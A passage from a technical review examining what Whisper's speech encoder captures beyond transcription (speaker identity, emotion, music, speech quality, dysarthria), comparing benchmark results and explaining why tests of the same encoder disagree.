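3. They trained a smaller head that shrinks the vectors from those four layers, combines them and learns which features to emphasise.

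All the systems below used VoxCeleb1 for training on speakers.

| System | Trained parameters | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Whisper vectors, compared directly | None | 44.4% |
| Speaker network on spectrogram features | 20.8 million | 4.4% |
| Same network on Whisper's best single layer | 20.8 million | 2.9% |
| Weighted sum of all 32 Whisper layers | 1.2 million | 3.3% |
| Whisper-SV, four layers | 5.3 million | 2.2% |
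| HuBERT Large, fully fine-tuned | 300 million | 2.4% |

The first row shows that the speaker's identity has little effect on the overall distances between Whisper's vectors. Yet the same speaker network made a third fewer errors with Whisper's vectors than with ordinary spectrogram features. Whisper's encoder therefore keeps a good deal of information about who is speaking, but a network must be trained to extract it.

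Some of the improvement probably comes from the variety of Whisper's training recordings. The spectrogram system's error fell to 3.0%, almost level with Whisper's best layer, when Zhang, Jiang and colleagues added artificial noise and echo to its training data. Whisper-SV also loses its advantage when labelled speech is plentiful. When trained on the larger VoxCeleb2 collection, it had an error of 1.7%, while a dedicated speaker network trained on the same collection with added distortions reached 0.9%.

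Broader facts about the speaker, such as sex, are easier to extract. *Beyond Transcription* (2025), a study of what Whisper's layers contain, reports that a linear probe on layer 25 of the encoder could tell men's voices from women's 94.6% of the time. In X-ARES, Whisper Base scored 97.3% on a similar task.

Results from *MAEB* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 50 models, seem to contradict this. Whisper Medium identified the speaker's gender only 59.2% of the time, compared with 94.4% for a version of the audio-text model CLAP. In identifying the language spoken in the same recordings, Whisper scored 99.4% and CLAP 30.0%. El Assadi and colleagues see a trade-off between acoustic and linguistic information.

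However, their probes had only eight labelled examples per class. Sixteen clips are very few for learning which direction in a 1,024-number vector separates men's from women's voices, especially if the clips differ more in other ways. Since probes with more training data do well, Whisper's vectors probably contain the speaker's gender, but it accounts for little of the variation between them. The recordings also differed between the tests, which could explain part of the gap.

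### Twenty-two tasks in one average

X-ARES is the most convenient overview of the encoder's range because it uses one procedure for all its tasks. Zhang and colleagues froze 13 encoders and trained a linear layer for each task. Whisper Base came second with an average of 0.646, behind Dasheng at 0.696 and ahead of HuBERT at 0.602. WavLM scored 0.525 and BEATs 0.451.

Second place makes Whisper look more versatile than it is. The average, $S$, gives each task a weight equal to the size of its test set:

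$$S = \frac{\sum_i n_i m_i}{\sum_i n_i},$$

where $m_i$ is the encoder's score on task $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $n_i$ is the number of test clips. VoxCeleb1's usual test set has 8,251 clips, while the whole of GTZAN, the music dataset, has 1,000. A point gained on speakers therefore counts at least eight times as much as a point gained on genre, if X-ARES keeps the usual test set.

Zhang and colleagues have published the individual scores for four encoders, though the totals differ slightly from those in their paper. Every task has equal weight in the first four columns below.

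| Encoder | Speech (11 tasks) | Sound (7 tasks) | Music (4 tasks) | All 22, equal weight | All 22, weighted by test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasheng | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Whisper Base | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| data2vec | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

When every task counts equally, Whisper's average falls from 0.63 to 0.54 while Dasheng's stays the same, so Whisper's deficit to Dasheng more than doubles. The weighting also reverses the order of data2vec and wav2vec 2.0, so Whisper's lead over HuBERT might depend on the weights too.

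On everyday sound and music, Whisper Base is barely better than wav2vec 2.0. Gong and colleagues found that Whisper was well ahead of self-supervised speech encoders on AudioSet, but they used the much larger Whisper-Large encoder and drew on all its layers.

*The ICME 2025 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge* (Zhang, Dinkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same benchmark and formula. It justifies the weights by saying that test-set size reflects a task's significance. That is hard to accept, because a large test set makes a score more precise but doesn't make the task more important to users.

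The competition's organisers added five private test sets, including one on whether a recording comes from inside a car and one on detecting finger snaps, each with 15,000 clips. With these included, Whisper's weighted average rose from 0.632 to 0.740 without any change to the encoder. The car and finger-snap tasks have only two classes each, and X-ARES doesn't correct accuracy for chance, so guessing would score about 0.5 on each if the classes were equally common.

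MAEB ranks the models on each task and combines the ranks, so every task counts equally, whatever the size of its test set. Whisper Medium came third over 30 tasks, even though it couldn't be tested on those that match audio to text. But 23 of the 30 tasks involve language, and equal weighting doesn't correct for the advantage this gives a model trained on speech in nearly a hundred languages.

### A rival of the same size

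Whisper Base's weak scores might reflect its small size. *MiDashengLM* (2025), a paper from the technology company Xiaomi, controls for size by comparing the encoder of Whisper large-v3, which has 638 million parameters, with a Dasheng encoder that has 630 million. Xiaomi had trained this Dasheng encoder further to produce written descriptions of speech, sound and music. Both encoders stayed frozen during the X-ARES evaluation.

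Whisper won 4 of the 22 tasks: transcription, language identification, keyword spotting and counting how many people are talking at once. It won these by only 0.3 to 5.1 points and lost many others by much more. For example, it scored 62.5% on ESC-50, where Dasheng scored 94.3%, and 24.8% on VoxCeleb1 speaker recognition, where Dasheng scored 73.3%.

Xiaomi's researchers developed both Dasheng and the benchmark, so a test by an independent group would be more convincing. The descriptions might also have given their encoder an unfair advantage, because Xiaomi's software labelled the training clips with details such as the speaker's gender and emotion before a language model wrote the text. But the earlier, smaller Dasheng never trained on descriptions and beat Whisper large-v3 on speakers by an even wider margin, scoring 78.0%, so its advantage there must come from something else.

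Whisper may be the strongest speech encoder for acted emotion, but at least one general audio encoder has outscored it. In EmoBox, Whisper large-v3 beat every self-supervised speech encoder on CREMA-D, though the test included no general audio encoder. In Xiaomi's comparison, the general audio encoder Dasheng beat Whisper by 77.0% to 71.3% on CREMA-D and by 76.1% to 68.5% on RAVDESS.

Larger Whisper models are better at most tasks, but apparently not at identifying speakers. From Whisper Base to large-v3, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 97.8% on intent classification and from 57.2% to 71.3% on CREMA-D, but fell from 38.8% to 24.8% on speaker identification. The scores come from separate reports that may have used different versions of the benchmark, so the drop needs confirmation. The last dozen layers of the large encoder may explain it by making speaker identity harder for a linear layer to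 extract, since Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found the best speaker information well before the final layer.

### Music

In Xiaomi's test, Whisper large-v3 identified the genre of 71.8% of GTZAN's recordings, against 88.6% for Dasheng. *Whisper-AuT* (2026), a paper on a version of Whisper adapted to sound and music, reports 81.0% for the original large-v3 with a different linear probe. Either way, an encoder trained on transcripts can sort music by genre far better than chance. Whisper also recognised instruments fairly well, scoring 63.5% against Dasheng's 72.2%.

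Whisper does much worse at detecting musical notes. On MAESTRO, a collection of piano recordings, the head has to detect which of the piano's 88 notes are sounding. Whisper large-v3 scored 0.0 out of 100 and Whisper Base scored 1.1, while the two Dasheng encoders scored 54.5 and 52.4. Even wav2vec 2.0 scored 18.0.

Mel bands blur fine differences in pitch, but Whisper's input must still contain the information needed to find many of the notes, because Dasheng finds them from a mel spectrogram with only 64 bands, half as many as large-v3's. Whisper's encoder either loses this information or stores it in a form that a linear layer can't extract.

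A score of exactly zero also seems partly due to a flaw in the test. Most of the 88 notes are silent at any moment, so a poorly trained head can keep its error low by always predicting "no note". The task is scored by F1, which is zero if the head never predicts a note. X-ARES uses fixed training settings for each task, and different settings might produce a low score instead of zero.

*Music Flamingo* (2025), which presents a language model that answers questions about music, reports a similar split. Linear probes on two encoders built on Whisper's design and further trained to describe audio were accurate on genre but comparatively poor at identifying the musical key, which depends on exact pitch. The authors plan to try an encoder that preserves more low-level detail.

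### Speech quality and dysarthria

Whisper's encoder is very useful for judging how good a recording sounds, even though a recogniser trained on noisy web audio might be expected to ignore this. In *WhiSQA*, Close, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts the average rating listeners would give a speech recording for quality, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. The system feeds a weighted sum of the layers of Whisper Small's encoder to a head with four Transformer layers.

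The predictions' rank correlation with human ratings averaged 0.92 over three test sets. MSQAT, an earlier system trained on the same data, reached 0.89. Close and colleagues also compared their system with one that has a similar head but uses the self-supervised encoder XLS-R. With matching training data, correlations averaged 0.89 for Whisper and 0.87 for XLS-R. Whisper's lead is small, but this is one of the few tasks unrelated to words where it leads.

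The head needs suitable ratings to learn from. When Close and colleagues trained it only on a dataset with ratings collected by another method, the correlation fell to 0.37, even though the encoder was the same. A low score on this task can therefore easily result from the labels.

Encoder features can also help detect dysarthria, a speech disorder in which neurological damage impairs articulation, voice and rhythm. In *Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment*, Yue, Kayande and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on the time-averaged output of each of Whisper Medium's 24 encoder layers. Layers 13 to 15 gave the best accuracy, 94.4%, at telling dysarthric from typical speech. Spectrogram features combined with pitch gave 82.8%, and always answering "typical" would give 65%. The last layers did almost as well as the middle ones.

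That 94.4% probably overstates how well the method would work on a new patient. The recordings come from only 15 people, eight of them with dysarthria. Yue and colleagues balanced the classes between training and test clips, but they don't report keeping all of a speaker's clips in the same set, so the classifier may have partly relied on recognising voices from training. Such overlap would matter even more for their second task, grading severity (94.1% accuracy), because every clip from a given speaker has the same grade.

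The spectrogram features could have benefited equally from familiar voices but did worse, so Whisper's vectors are the better of the two inputs. Yue and colleagues tested no other encoders, so it is unknown whether Whisper's vectors are better than theirs would be.

### Does closeness to transcription predict the order?

The table ranks the tasks by how far Whisper scores above or below its best rival. All but the speech-quality scores come from X-ARES, with a linear layer trained on top of a frozen Whisper large-v3. "Dasheng-C" is Xiaomi's large encoder trained on descriptions, and "Dasheng" is the smaller original. Scores are out of 100, but the measures vary by task, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

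| Task | Whisper | Best rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | 97.4 | 92.3 (Dasheng-C) | +5.1 |
| Speech quality (Whisper Small) | 92 | 89 (MSQAT) | +3 |
| Transcription | 90.0 | 89.3 (data2vec) | +0.7 |
| Keyword spotting | 97.7 | 97.4 (Dasheng-C) | +0.3 |
| Intent | 97.8 | 98.1 (Dasheng-C) | −0.3 |
| Detecting synthetic speech | 97.9 | 99.3 (Dasheng-C) | −1.4 |
| Coughs, laughs and other vocal sounds | 91.5 | 93.2 (Dasheng-C) | −1.7 |
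| Speaker's gender | 94.9 | 98.6 (Dasheng) | −3.7 |
| Number of people talking | 64.4 | 68.1 (Dasheng) | −3.7 |
| Emotion (CREMA-D) | 71.3 | 77.0 (Dasheng-C) | −5.7 |
| Musical instruments | 63.5 | 72.2 (Dasheng-C) | −8.7 |
| Music genre (GTZAN) | 71.8 | 88.6 (Dasheng-C) | −16.8 |
| Everyday sounds (ESC-50) | 62.5 | 97 (CED) | −34.5 |
| Speaker identity | 24.8 | 78.0 (Dasheng) | −53.2 |
| Piano notes | 0.0 | 54.5 (Dasheng-C) | −54.5 |

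Tasks closer to transcription generally rank higher, though the exact order doesn't always follow this pattern. The four tasks that depend on words or language are all in the top five. However, language identification hardly counts as transfer, because OpenAI trained Whisper to identify the language before transcribing. The tasks furthest behind involve music, everyday sounds or the identity of a voice, which a speech recogniser doesn't normally have to transcribe.

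Speech quality is the clearest exception, since transcripts don't include it. But poor quality makes words harder to recognise, so an encoder may benefit from representing it. Gong and colleagues make a similar argument about background noise. The near-ties on synthetic speech and vocal sounds are weaker exceptions, because the best encoders all score above 90 on those tasks and so their scores can't differ much.

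Whisper also seems to do worse when a task requires finer distinctions. Most transcripts include neither a speaker's gender nor their identity, but Whisper is 4 points behind on gender and 53 behind on identity, where the head has to choose among 1,251 people. It is also much closer to its rival on genre than on individual notes. Fine distinctions between words don't cause this problem. The intent task has 248 classes, and Whisper is practically level with the leader.

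Zhang, Jiang and colleagues succeeded on speaker identity with a larger head on selected layers, which suggests that the gap on this task also depends heavily on the linear head. Nobody has tried the same approach on the piano notes.

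## Why do tests of the same encoder give different answers?

In 2023, Gong and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last layer of Whisper's frozen encoder, and it correctly classified 87.0% of ESC-50's everyday sounds. The same kind of classifier scored 54.5% in *Whisper-AuT*, a 2026 Salesforce paper. *MiDashengLM* reports 62.5%. The first two tests seem identical because both groups averaged the last layer's vectors over time and trained a single linear layer on the result.

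Gaps this large can reverse a ranking when figures from different papers are combined. Gong and colleagues tested Whisper and HuBERT X-Large with the same head, which used a weighted sum of each encoder's layers. Whisper scored 90.2%, 8 points above HuBERT's 82.2%. But HuBERT's 82.2% is 28 points above Whisper's score in *Whisper-AuT*, so comparing those two figures would put HuBERT ahead. Salesforce's researchers also trained Whisper further on sound and music, which raised its score to 77.5%, still 9.5 points below one of the scores Gong and colleagues got from an original Whisper.

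### Two recipes for one test

| | Gong and colleagues | *Whisper-AuT* |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Whisper-Large, trained on the original 680,000 hours | Whisper large-v3 |
| Test clips | All 2,000, in five rounds | 400, in one round |
| Learning rate | Chosen by a search | Fixed at 0.001 |
| Padding vectors | Probably left out | Not stated |
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 54.5% |

ESC-50 has five parts, called folds. Gong and colleagues followed the official procedure, which is to train on four folds and test on the remaining one, repeating this until each fold has been tested. Salesforce's researchers tested only on the fifth. A fold has 400 clips, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the choice of fold explains little of a 32-point gap.

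The version of Whisper might explain more of the difference. Both low scores come from large-v3, which was trained mostly on transcripts produced by large-v2 rather than by people. But neither group tested both versions, and the version can't explain why large-v3 scored 54.5% in one paper and 62.5% in the other.

The training settings could matter a great deal. Salesforce's researchers made 50 passes over 1,600 clips in batches of 64, for a total of 1,250 updates. Their optimiser, Adam, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each update. At a rate of 0.001, a weight would usually move by at most about 1.25 in the whole run. That is plenty if the vectors for different sounds are far apart, but may be too little if they are close together. The paper doesn't mention normalising the vectors, which would have spread them out.

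### Five seconds of sound in a 30-second window

Whisper's fixed window could push the averaged vectors close together. A five-second clip fills only 250 of the 1,500 output vectors, and padding fills the rest. If $\bar{s}$ is the average of the vectors for the sound and $\bar{p}$ is the average for the padding, a plain average over the window is

$$\bar{h} = \frac{250}{1500}\,\bar{s} + \frac{1250}{1500}\,\bar{p} = \frac{1}{6}\,\bar{s} + \frac{5}{6}\,\bar{p}.$$

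The sound gets one sixth of the weight, but this doesn't necessarily destroy any information. If $\bar{p}$ were the same for every clip, a linear layer could multiply its weights by six, adjust its bias, and produce the same scores it would get from $\bar{s}$ alone. But training has to reach those larger weights, and 1,250 small updates may not be enough. The padding vectors also differ somewhat between clips, because each vector can draw on the whole window. Some of that variation may help to identify the sound, and the rest is noise.

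Padding may explain the low score, but *Whisper-AuT* doesn't say whether the average included it. Gong and colleagues report 500 vectors per layer for a ten-second clip, which suggests that they left the padding out. Four runs on one version of Whisper, using each group's training settings with and without the padding vectors, would show whether padding is the cause.

Padding may do little harm if the tester normalises the averaged vectors, which can undo much of the dilution. Shendabadi and colleagues normalised theirs and got good results on emotion recognition with the padding included. Padding is probably riskiest when the classifier receives unscaled vectors and its training stops early.

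A tester can avoid the problem by averaging only the vectors that cover real sound. *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026) gives the formula, which its authors used with WavLM:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t m_t\, h_t}{\max\left(\sum_t m_t,\ 1\right)},$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for a real vector and 0 for padding. Without this mask, the average depends on the length of the clip. That can raise a score as well as lower it. If the angry clips in a dataset tend to be shorter than the sad ones, the amount of padding in the average tells the classifier something about the emotion without any help from the voice.

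Removing the padding before the encoder runs is riskier. *Moonshine* (2024), a paper on live transcription, reports that Whisper's design can process shorter inputs but that its transcripts get worse. According to *NPUsper* (2026), which is about running Whisper on phones, short inputs without padding also make the model output words that weren't spoken more often. Skipping the padding is tempting because it saves time; padding to nearly 30 seconds made the encoder take 3.8 times as long. The standard Hugging Face version of the encoder rejects short inputs, so developers who want to use them have to relax that check, as in *ultravox-v0_3 / whisper_model_modified.py*. Both papers' results concern transcription, but they suggest that a tester who skips the padding is giving Whisper inputs unlike those it was trained on.

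For WavLM, by contrast, Elabid and Arar (2026) recommend using no padding, because it also changes the model's vectors for the real speech. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, they measured an average change of 31% at the fourth layer of WavLM Base in a sample of untrimmed recordings. One of the model's first steps normalises each channel over the whole input, including the added zeros, and a mask in the later layers reduced the change but didn't remove it. The effect on accuracy was mixed, as padding raised the error on some datasets and lowered it on others. A comparison that pads the input for both Whisper and WavLM, or for neither, may put one of them at a disadvantage.

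### When the clip fills the window

Whisper large-v3 identified the genre of GTZAN's music clips correctly 81.0% of the time in *Whisper-AuT* but 71.8% in *MiDashengLM*, although both groups froze the encoder and trained a small head. Padding can't explain the difference, because the clips last 30 seconds and fill Whisper's window.

The way Salesforce's researchers divided the clips may have raised their score. They trained on 80% of the clips and tested once on the other 200, so the score has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. They balanced the genres but don't mention keeping each artist's clips in the same set. GTZAN includes many artists more than once, so a classifier can get some answers right by recognising a band from the training set. The training settings also differed. Xiaomi used X-ARES's fixed settings, which may not suit this encoder.

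The two papers have three datasets in common, and the differences between their scores for large-v3 follow a pattern.

| Dataset | Clip length | Share of the window | *Whisper-AuT* | *MiDashengLM* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTZAN (genre) | 30 seconds | 100% | 81.0% | 71.8% | +9.2 |
| ESC-50 (everyday sounds) | 5 seconds | 17% | 54.5% | 62.5% | −8.0 |
| Speech Commands (keywords) | About 1 second | 3% | 87.6% | 97.7% | −10.1 |

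Whisper's results in *Whisper-AuT* get worse relative to those in *MiDashengLM* as the clips get shorter. Dilution by padding in the Salesforce test would produce this pattern, but three datasets are too few to establish it. The keyword tests also differ, with 12 classes in *Whisper-AuT* and 30 in X-ARES. Even so, Whisper's 87.6% in *Whisper-AuT* is surprisingly low for such a large model. Chemudupati and colleagues got 97.6% with the much smaller Whisper Base on the same SUPERB version of the task as Salesforce, although they probably used the decoder's vectors.

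### Which layer the tester reads

The choice of layer changes some results by almost 30 points in the most detailed published set of scores for Whisper's layers. In *What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?*, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network on each layer of several models, using ten tasks from the Dynamic-SUPERB benchmark. The table shows five of the tasks for Whisper large-v2. The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

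| Task | Random guessing | Layer 5 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the microphone | 33.5 | 92.1 | 84.2 | 71.0 | 63.3 |
| Everyday sounds, 10 classes | 9.9 | 87.2 | 86.2 | 92.0 | 93.1 |
| Accent | 9.7 | 88.1 | 94.7 | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| Intent of a command | 15.3 | 40.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 63.7 |
| Emotion in television dialogue | 11.3 | 21.0 | 20.1 | 21.3 | 21.6 |

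Someone who tested only layer 5 would conclude that Whisper is better at judging how far away a speaker is than at naming sounds, but at the last layer it is 30 points worse. The speaker's distance, which doesn't affect the correct transcript, becomes harder to extract in higher layers, while intent, which depends on the words, becomes easier. The sounds in this test come from ESC-50, but with 10 classes instead of 50, so the 93.1 isn't comparable with the three earlier results.

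The choice of layer can also change which encoder scores higher. Suppose encoder A scores 80% with a middle layer and 60% with its last, while encoder B scores 75% and 72%. B leads by 12 points when the test uses each encoder's last layer, but A leads by 5 when it uses each encoder's best layer.

Which layer works best depends on the encoder and the task. In Gong and colleagues' test, accuracy on everyday sounds fell in the deeper layers of the other recognisers but not in Whisper's, so a last-layer test favours Whisper on that task. The same kind of test puts Whisper at a disadvantage on speaker identity, because the best layers for that task in Whisper-SV were between the 17th and the 23rd of 32. EmoBox left out wav2vec 2.0 Large because the model's last layer did so badly on emotion.

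The highest score among an encoder's 32 layers is likely to be partly luck. Waheed and colleagues report that a layer's score on everyday sounds typically varied by 2 to 6 points between their five groups of test clips, so layer 14's score of 93.2 is no reason to prefer it to layer 32, which scored 93.1. In a fair comparison, researchers choose each encoder's layer using separate development clips and then report one test score.

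A layer ranking can also depend on a flaw in the dataset. In ASVspoof 2019, a benchmark for detecting synthetic speech, genuine recordings have longer silences at the start and end than fake ones, so a detector can do well partly by measuring silence. Elabid and Arar trained classifiers on each of WavLM Base's 12 layers, with and without those silences. They compared the two layer rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.58, so about 14 of the 66 pairs of layers were in the opposite order without the silences.

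After trimming, the first two layers fell to near the bottom of the ranking, so their original positions had depended heavily on silence. When Elabid and Arar trained on untrimmed recordings and trimmed only the test clips, the error rate rose by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the layer. The best layer was still the fifth after mild trimming, but it changed to the sixth under the strictest trimming, which may also have removed quiet speech. They did not test Whisper, but the same flaw could affect any encoder on that dataset.

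### Readable, but not close together

In X-ARES, Whisper Base averages 0.646 with a trained linear layer, which ranks it second among the 13 encoders. With nearest neighbours, it averages 0.301 and ranks ninth. The same change moves HuBERT from fourth to last and the sound tagger CED from seventh to first.

Part of this shift comes from the choice of tasks. Zhang and colleagues could use nearest neighbours on only 16 of their 22 tasks. The other six include speech recognition, where Whisper scored 0.80 and CED scored zero, so leaving it out helps CED and hurts Whisper. But Whisper was weak on some of the omitted tasks, such as piano notes, so the omissions are unlikely to explain most of its fall.

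The rest of the difference is mainly due to the scoring method. A linear layer can give the useful numbers in the encoder's output more weight, but nearest neighbours can't. For example, if an encoder produced only two numbers per clip, one depending on the words and the other on the tone, a linear layer trained to recognise emotion could give the tone number more weight, while nearest neighbours would still match clips partly by their words.

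| Training clip | Words | Tone | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Happy |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | Happy |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | Happy |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | Sad |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | Sad |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | Sad |

A linear classifier can label every clip correctly with the rule "happy if the second number is above 0.5". A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new sad clip at (4, 0) as happy, because the nearest clip is clip 2, a happy clip at a distance of 1, while the closest sad clips are at a distance of 2. It also labels a new happy clip at (6, 1) as sad, because the nearest clip is clip 5, which is sad. Both errors occur even though the encoder records tone perfectly, because the words influence distance more than tone does.

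Dividing the first number by ten fixes both errors. The new sad clip moves to (0.4, 0), and its nearest neighbours are now sad clips, at a distance of 0.2. This rescaling adds no information, so a poor nearest-neighbour score may reflect the scale of an encoder's numbers more than the information in them.

The same effect appears in Whisper itself. Waheed and colleagues also ran a nearest-neighbour classifier on every layer. At the last layer of large-v2, it scored 36.4 at classifying the speaker's distance, barely above random guessing, while the small neural network scored 63.3 from the same vectors. They had already standardised each number in the vectors, so standardising isn't always enough, perhaps because hundreds of the numbers vary with the words.

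Zhang and colleagues suggest that speech encoders do badly with nearest neighbours because they learn to classify short moments rather than whole clips, and because sound-event encoders train on more varied recordings. Neither reason explains Whisper's result well. WavLM, another speech encoder, also learns from short moments, and it scored 0.437. Whisper scored lower than WavLM even though its training recordings were unusually varied.

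Preparing the vectors differently may help Whisper considerably. Vectors from large models often lie in a narrow cone, so they all point in roughly the same direction (Basha, Zai and colleagues, 2025). *VocSim*, their benchmark for testing encoders without training a classifier, therefore applies principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the vectors vary, and rescales the result without using any labels. Whisper large-v3 did very well in the benchmark's nearest-neighbour tests after this step.

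That result doesn't directly contradict the one from Zhang and colleagues, because it came from a much larger model and different tasks. VocSim mostly tests whether two clips contain the same word, phrase, call or type of sound, which suits an encoder trained on transcripts. X-ARES also tests recognition of the speaker and their mood. Whisper's advantage was limited even on words. The models' nearest-neighbour results fell sharply on unpublished field recordings in Shipibo-Conibo and Chintang, two languages with few speakers, although they stayed above chance.

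Results also depend on how a test measures the distance between two vectors. Basha and colleagues found that Whisper did best when they compared the rank order of the numbers in each vector, while WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 remained competitive when they used ordinary distances or angles. A benchmark that uses the same measure for every encoder therefore favours some of them.

### What a study needs to report

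Readers can compare a score with one from another paper only if both studies give the following details:

- The exact version of the encoder, and whether the vectors come from the encoder or the decoder.
- The layer or combination of layers, and which clips the researchers used to choose it.
- The treatment of padding and silence, before the encoder and in the average.
- Any normalisation of the vectors, the type and size of the head, and how the researchers chose its training settings.
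- The number of classes and test clips, and whether clips from one speaker or artist appear in both training and test sets.
- The score that guessing would get, and for nearest neighbours the measure of distance.

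## Is it the training task or the training data that decides what transfers?

Comparing released models can't answer this question, because Whisper differs from its rivals in almost everything. Whisper large-v3 and WavLM-Large, for example, have different training targets, recordings, languages, sizes and inputs. If Whisper beats WavLM at recognising emotion in Italian, any of these differences could be the reason. Experiments that change only one of these factors give better evidence, but there are few of them, and most use other encoders, so their results apply to Whisper only by analogy.

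### What the training loss leaves open

Let $X$ be a recording, $Y$ its transcript, $E$ the speaker's emotion and $Z$ the encoder's output. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to give the correct transcript a high probability $q(Y \mid Z)$, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(Y \mid Z)\right] \;\ge\; H(Y \mid Z) = H(Y) - I(Y;Z).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the transcript before anyone hears the recording. It depends only on the data, so training lowers the loss by increasing $I(Y;Z)$, the amount by which the encoder's output reduces that uncertainty. The emotion $E$ doesn't appear in the formula, so an encoder that keeps every detail of the voice can reach the same loss as one that keeps only the words.

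If the transcript can be recovered exactly from $Z$, the information about emotion must lie between two limits:

$$I(Y;E) \;\le\; I(Z;E) \;\le\; I(X;E).$$

A speech-recognition encoder retains at least the emotional information in the words and at most all the emotional information in the recording. RAVDESS uses the same sentences for every emotion, so the lower limit there is about zero. The training loss doesn't determine where an encoder falls between these limits.

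Other pressures push the encoder to discard details that don't help it work out the words. One is limited capacity. For a 30-second window, the encoder in Whisper large-v3 takes in 384,000 numbers and puts out 1,920,000, so any shortage of room must come from how much of that space the network needs for working out the words. Another is regularisation, which keeps a network's weights small or adds noise during training, and so discourages the network from keeping unhelpful details. The third is useful invariance. A network that represents a word in the same way for every speaker can apply what it learns from one voice to all the others.

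Some speech recognisers keep information that transcription doesn't require. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, removed information about the speaker's gender from each layer of recognisers built on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, so that a linear classifier could no longer detect it. This had little effect on transcription accuracy. The information may have come from the earlier self-supervised training, but training for transcription had not removed it.

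Other recognisers can lose most of the information about who is speaking. In *What does a network layer hear?*, Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) trained small recognisers on 100 hours of audiobooks, then trained a separate network to rebuild the speech from each layer. A speaker-verification system had an equal error rate of 4.4% on speech rebuilt from the first layer and 48.1%, close to guessing, on speech rebuilt from the last. Human listeners also struggled to tell apart the voices in speech rebuilt from the deep layers.

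These small recognisers used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which one thin output layer turns each vector into a letter or a blank. Xie, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, argue that such a layer is a bottleneck that pushes the encoder to compress its output. This supports the idea that Whisper's decoder reduces some of that pressure on its encoder. They also found that vectors from a Whisper encoder in a system called Voxtral were spread over more directions than those from another recogniser, FireRedASR. But FireRedASR's encoder had also trained with a decoder, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of a CTC layer.

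A probe measures only the part of $I(Z;E)$ that a small classifier can use. Sharon and colleagues used a linear probe to predict their 41 voice features from the layers of a recogniser they use for telephone calls. The median $R^2$ was 0.33 from the spectrogram, 0.53 after the first block of layers and 0.20 at the last layer. The first block can't add information about the recording, so it must have gathered information from neighbouring moments and made it easier to read. Sharon and colleagues argue that the later fall is a real loss, because a small neural network did even worse than the linear probe at the last layer (0.09), while loudness remained fairly easy to predict (0.71). This is reasonable evidence, though both small probes could miss information in an unfamiliar form.

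### The same network before and after speech recognition

Well before Whisper, Lakomkin, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Reusing Neural Speech Representations for Auditory Emotion Recognition*, trained a speech recogniser on 1,300 hours of English, froze it, and gave a simple classifier the averaged output of one layer at a time. On four emotions from the IEMOCAP dataset, the first recurrent layer gave 46% unweighted accuracy, the second 54% and the third 55%. A network trained from scratch on the emotion data reached 53% at best. Adding a trainable layer on top of the recogniser's second layer raised the score to 57%.

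They also found a unit in the second layer, number 840, whose activity followed the loudness of the speech, with an average correlation above 0.64. The unit had not been trained to do this, but loudness is useful for recognising speech because it helps to show where words begin and end.

An earlier attempt by Fayek and others had the opposite result. According to Lakomkin and colleagues, a recogniser trained on TIMIT, which contains only about five hours of read speech, did clearly worse on emotion than a network trained from scratch. The two studies used different networks as well as different amounts of speech, so they don't show that the amount of data caused the different results.

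Wav2vec 2.0 later made a cleaner test possible, because its developers released the same network before and after training it to transcribe 960 hours of audiobooks. In *Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings*, Pepino, Riera and Ferrer (2021) froze both versions of the Base model and trained the same small classifier on each. The scores are unweighted accuracies over four emotions for IEMOCAP and seven for RAVDESS.

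| Input to the classifier | IEMOCAP, before | IEMOCAP, after | RAVDESS, before | RAVDESS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution layers only | 60.3% | 57.3% | 65.4% | 58.8% |
| Last layer | 58.5% | 44.6% | 69.0% | 37.5% |
| Weighted sum of all layers | 67.2% | 63.8% | 84.3% | 68.7% |

After the network was trained for transcription, its last layer was worse for emotion recognition than a plain spectrogram, which scored 49.8% on IEMOCAP and 44.5% on RAVDESS. The drop was larger on RAVDESS, where the words don't help identify the emotion. Pepino and colleagues suggest that the network lost information, such as pitch, that matters for emotion but not for transcription.

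The weighted sum makes this harder to judge, because its score fell by only 3.4 points on IEMOCAP but by 15.6 on RAVDESS, where the test used three actors at most. In the doctoral thesis *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, Li (2025) tested the same two models on all 24 RAVDESS actors in turn, with all eight emotions, and the weighted sum's score fell only from 68.5% to 65.1%. Li's estimate of the loss is safer because it covers more actors, and because Pepino and colleagues normalised each speaker's features using that speaker's other recordings, which raised their RAVDESS scores.

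In Li's test, training on 960 hours of speech recognition hardly changed how well the best single layer, near the middle of the network, recognized emotion. Its score went from 65.2% to 65.6% on IEMOCAP and from 70.6% to 70.4% on RAVDESS. But the training made emotion hard to read from the last layer, which then scored only 47% to 52% on the two datasets.

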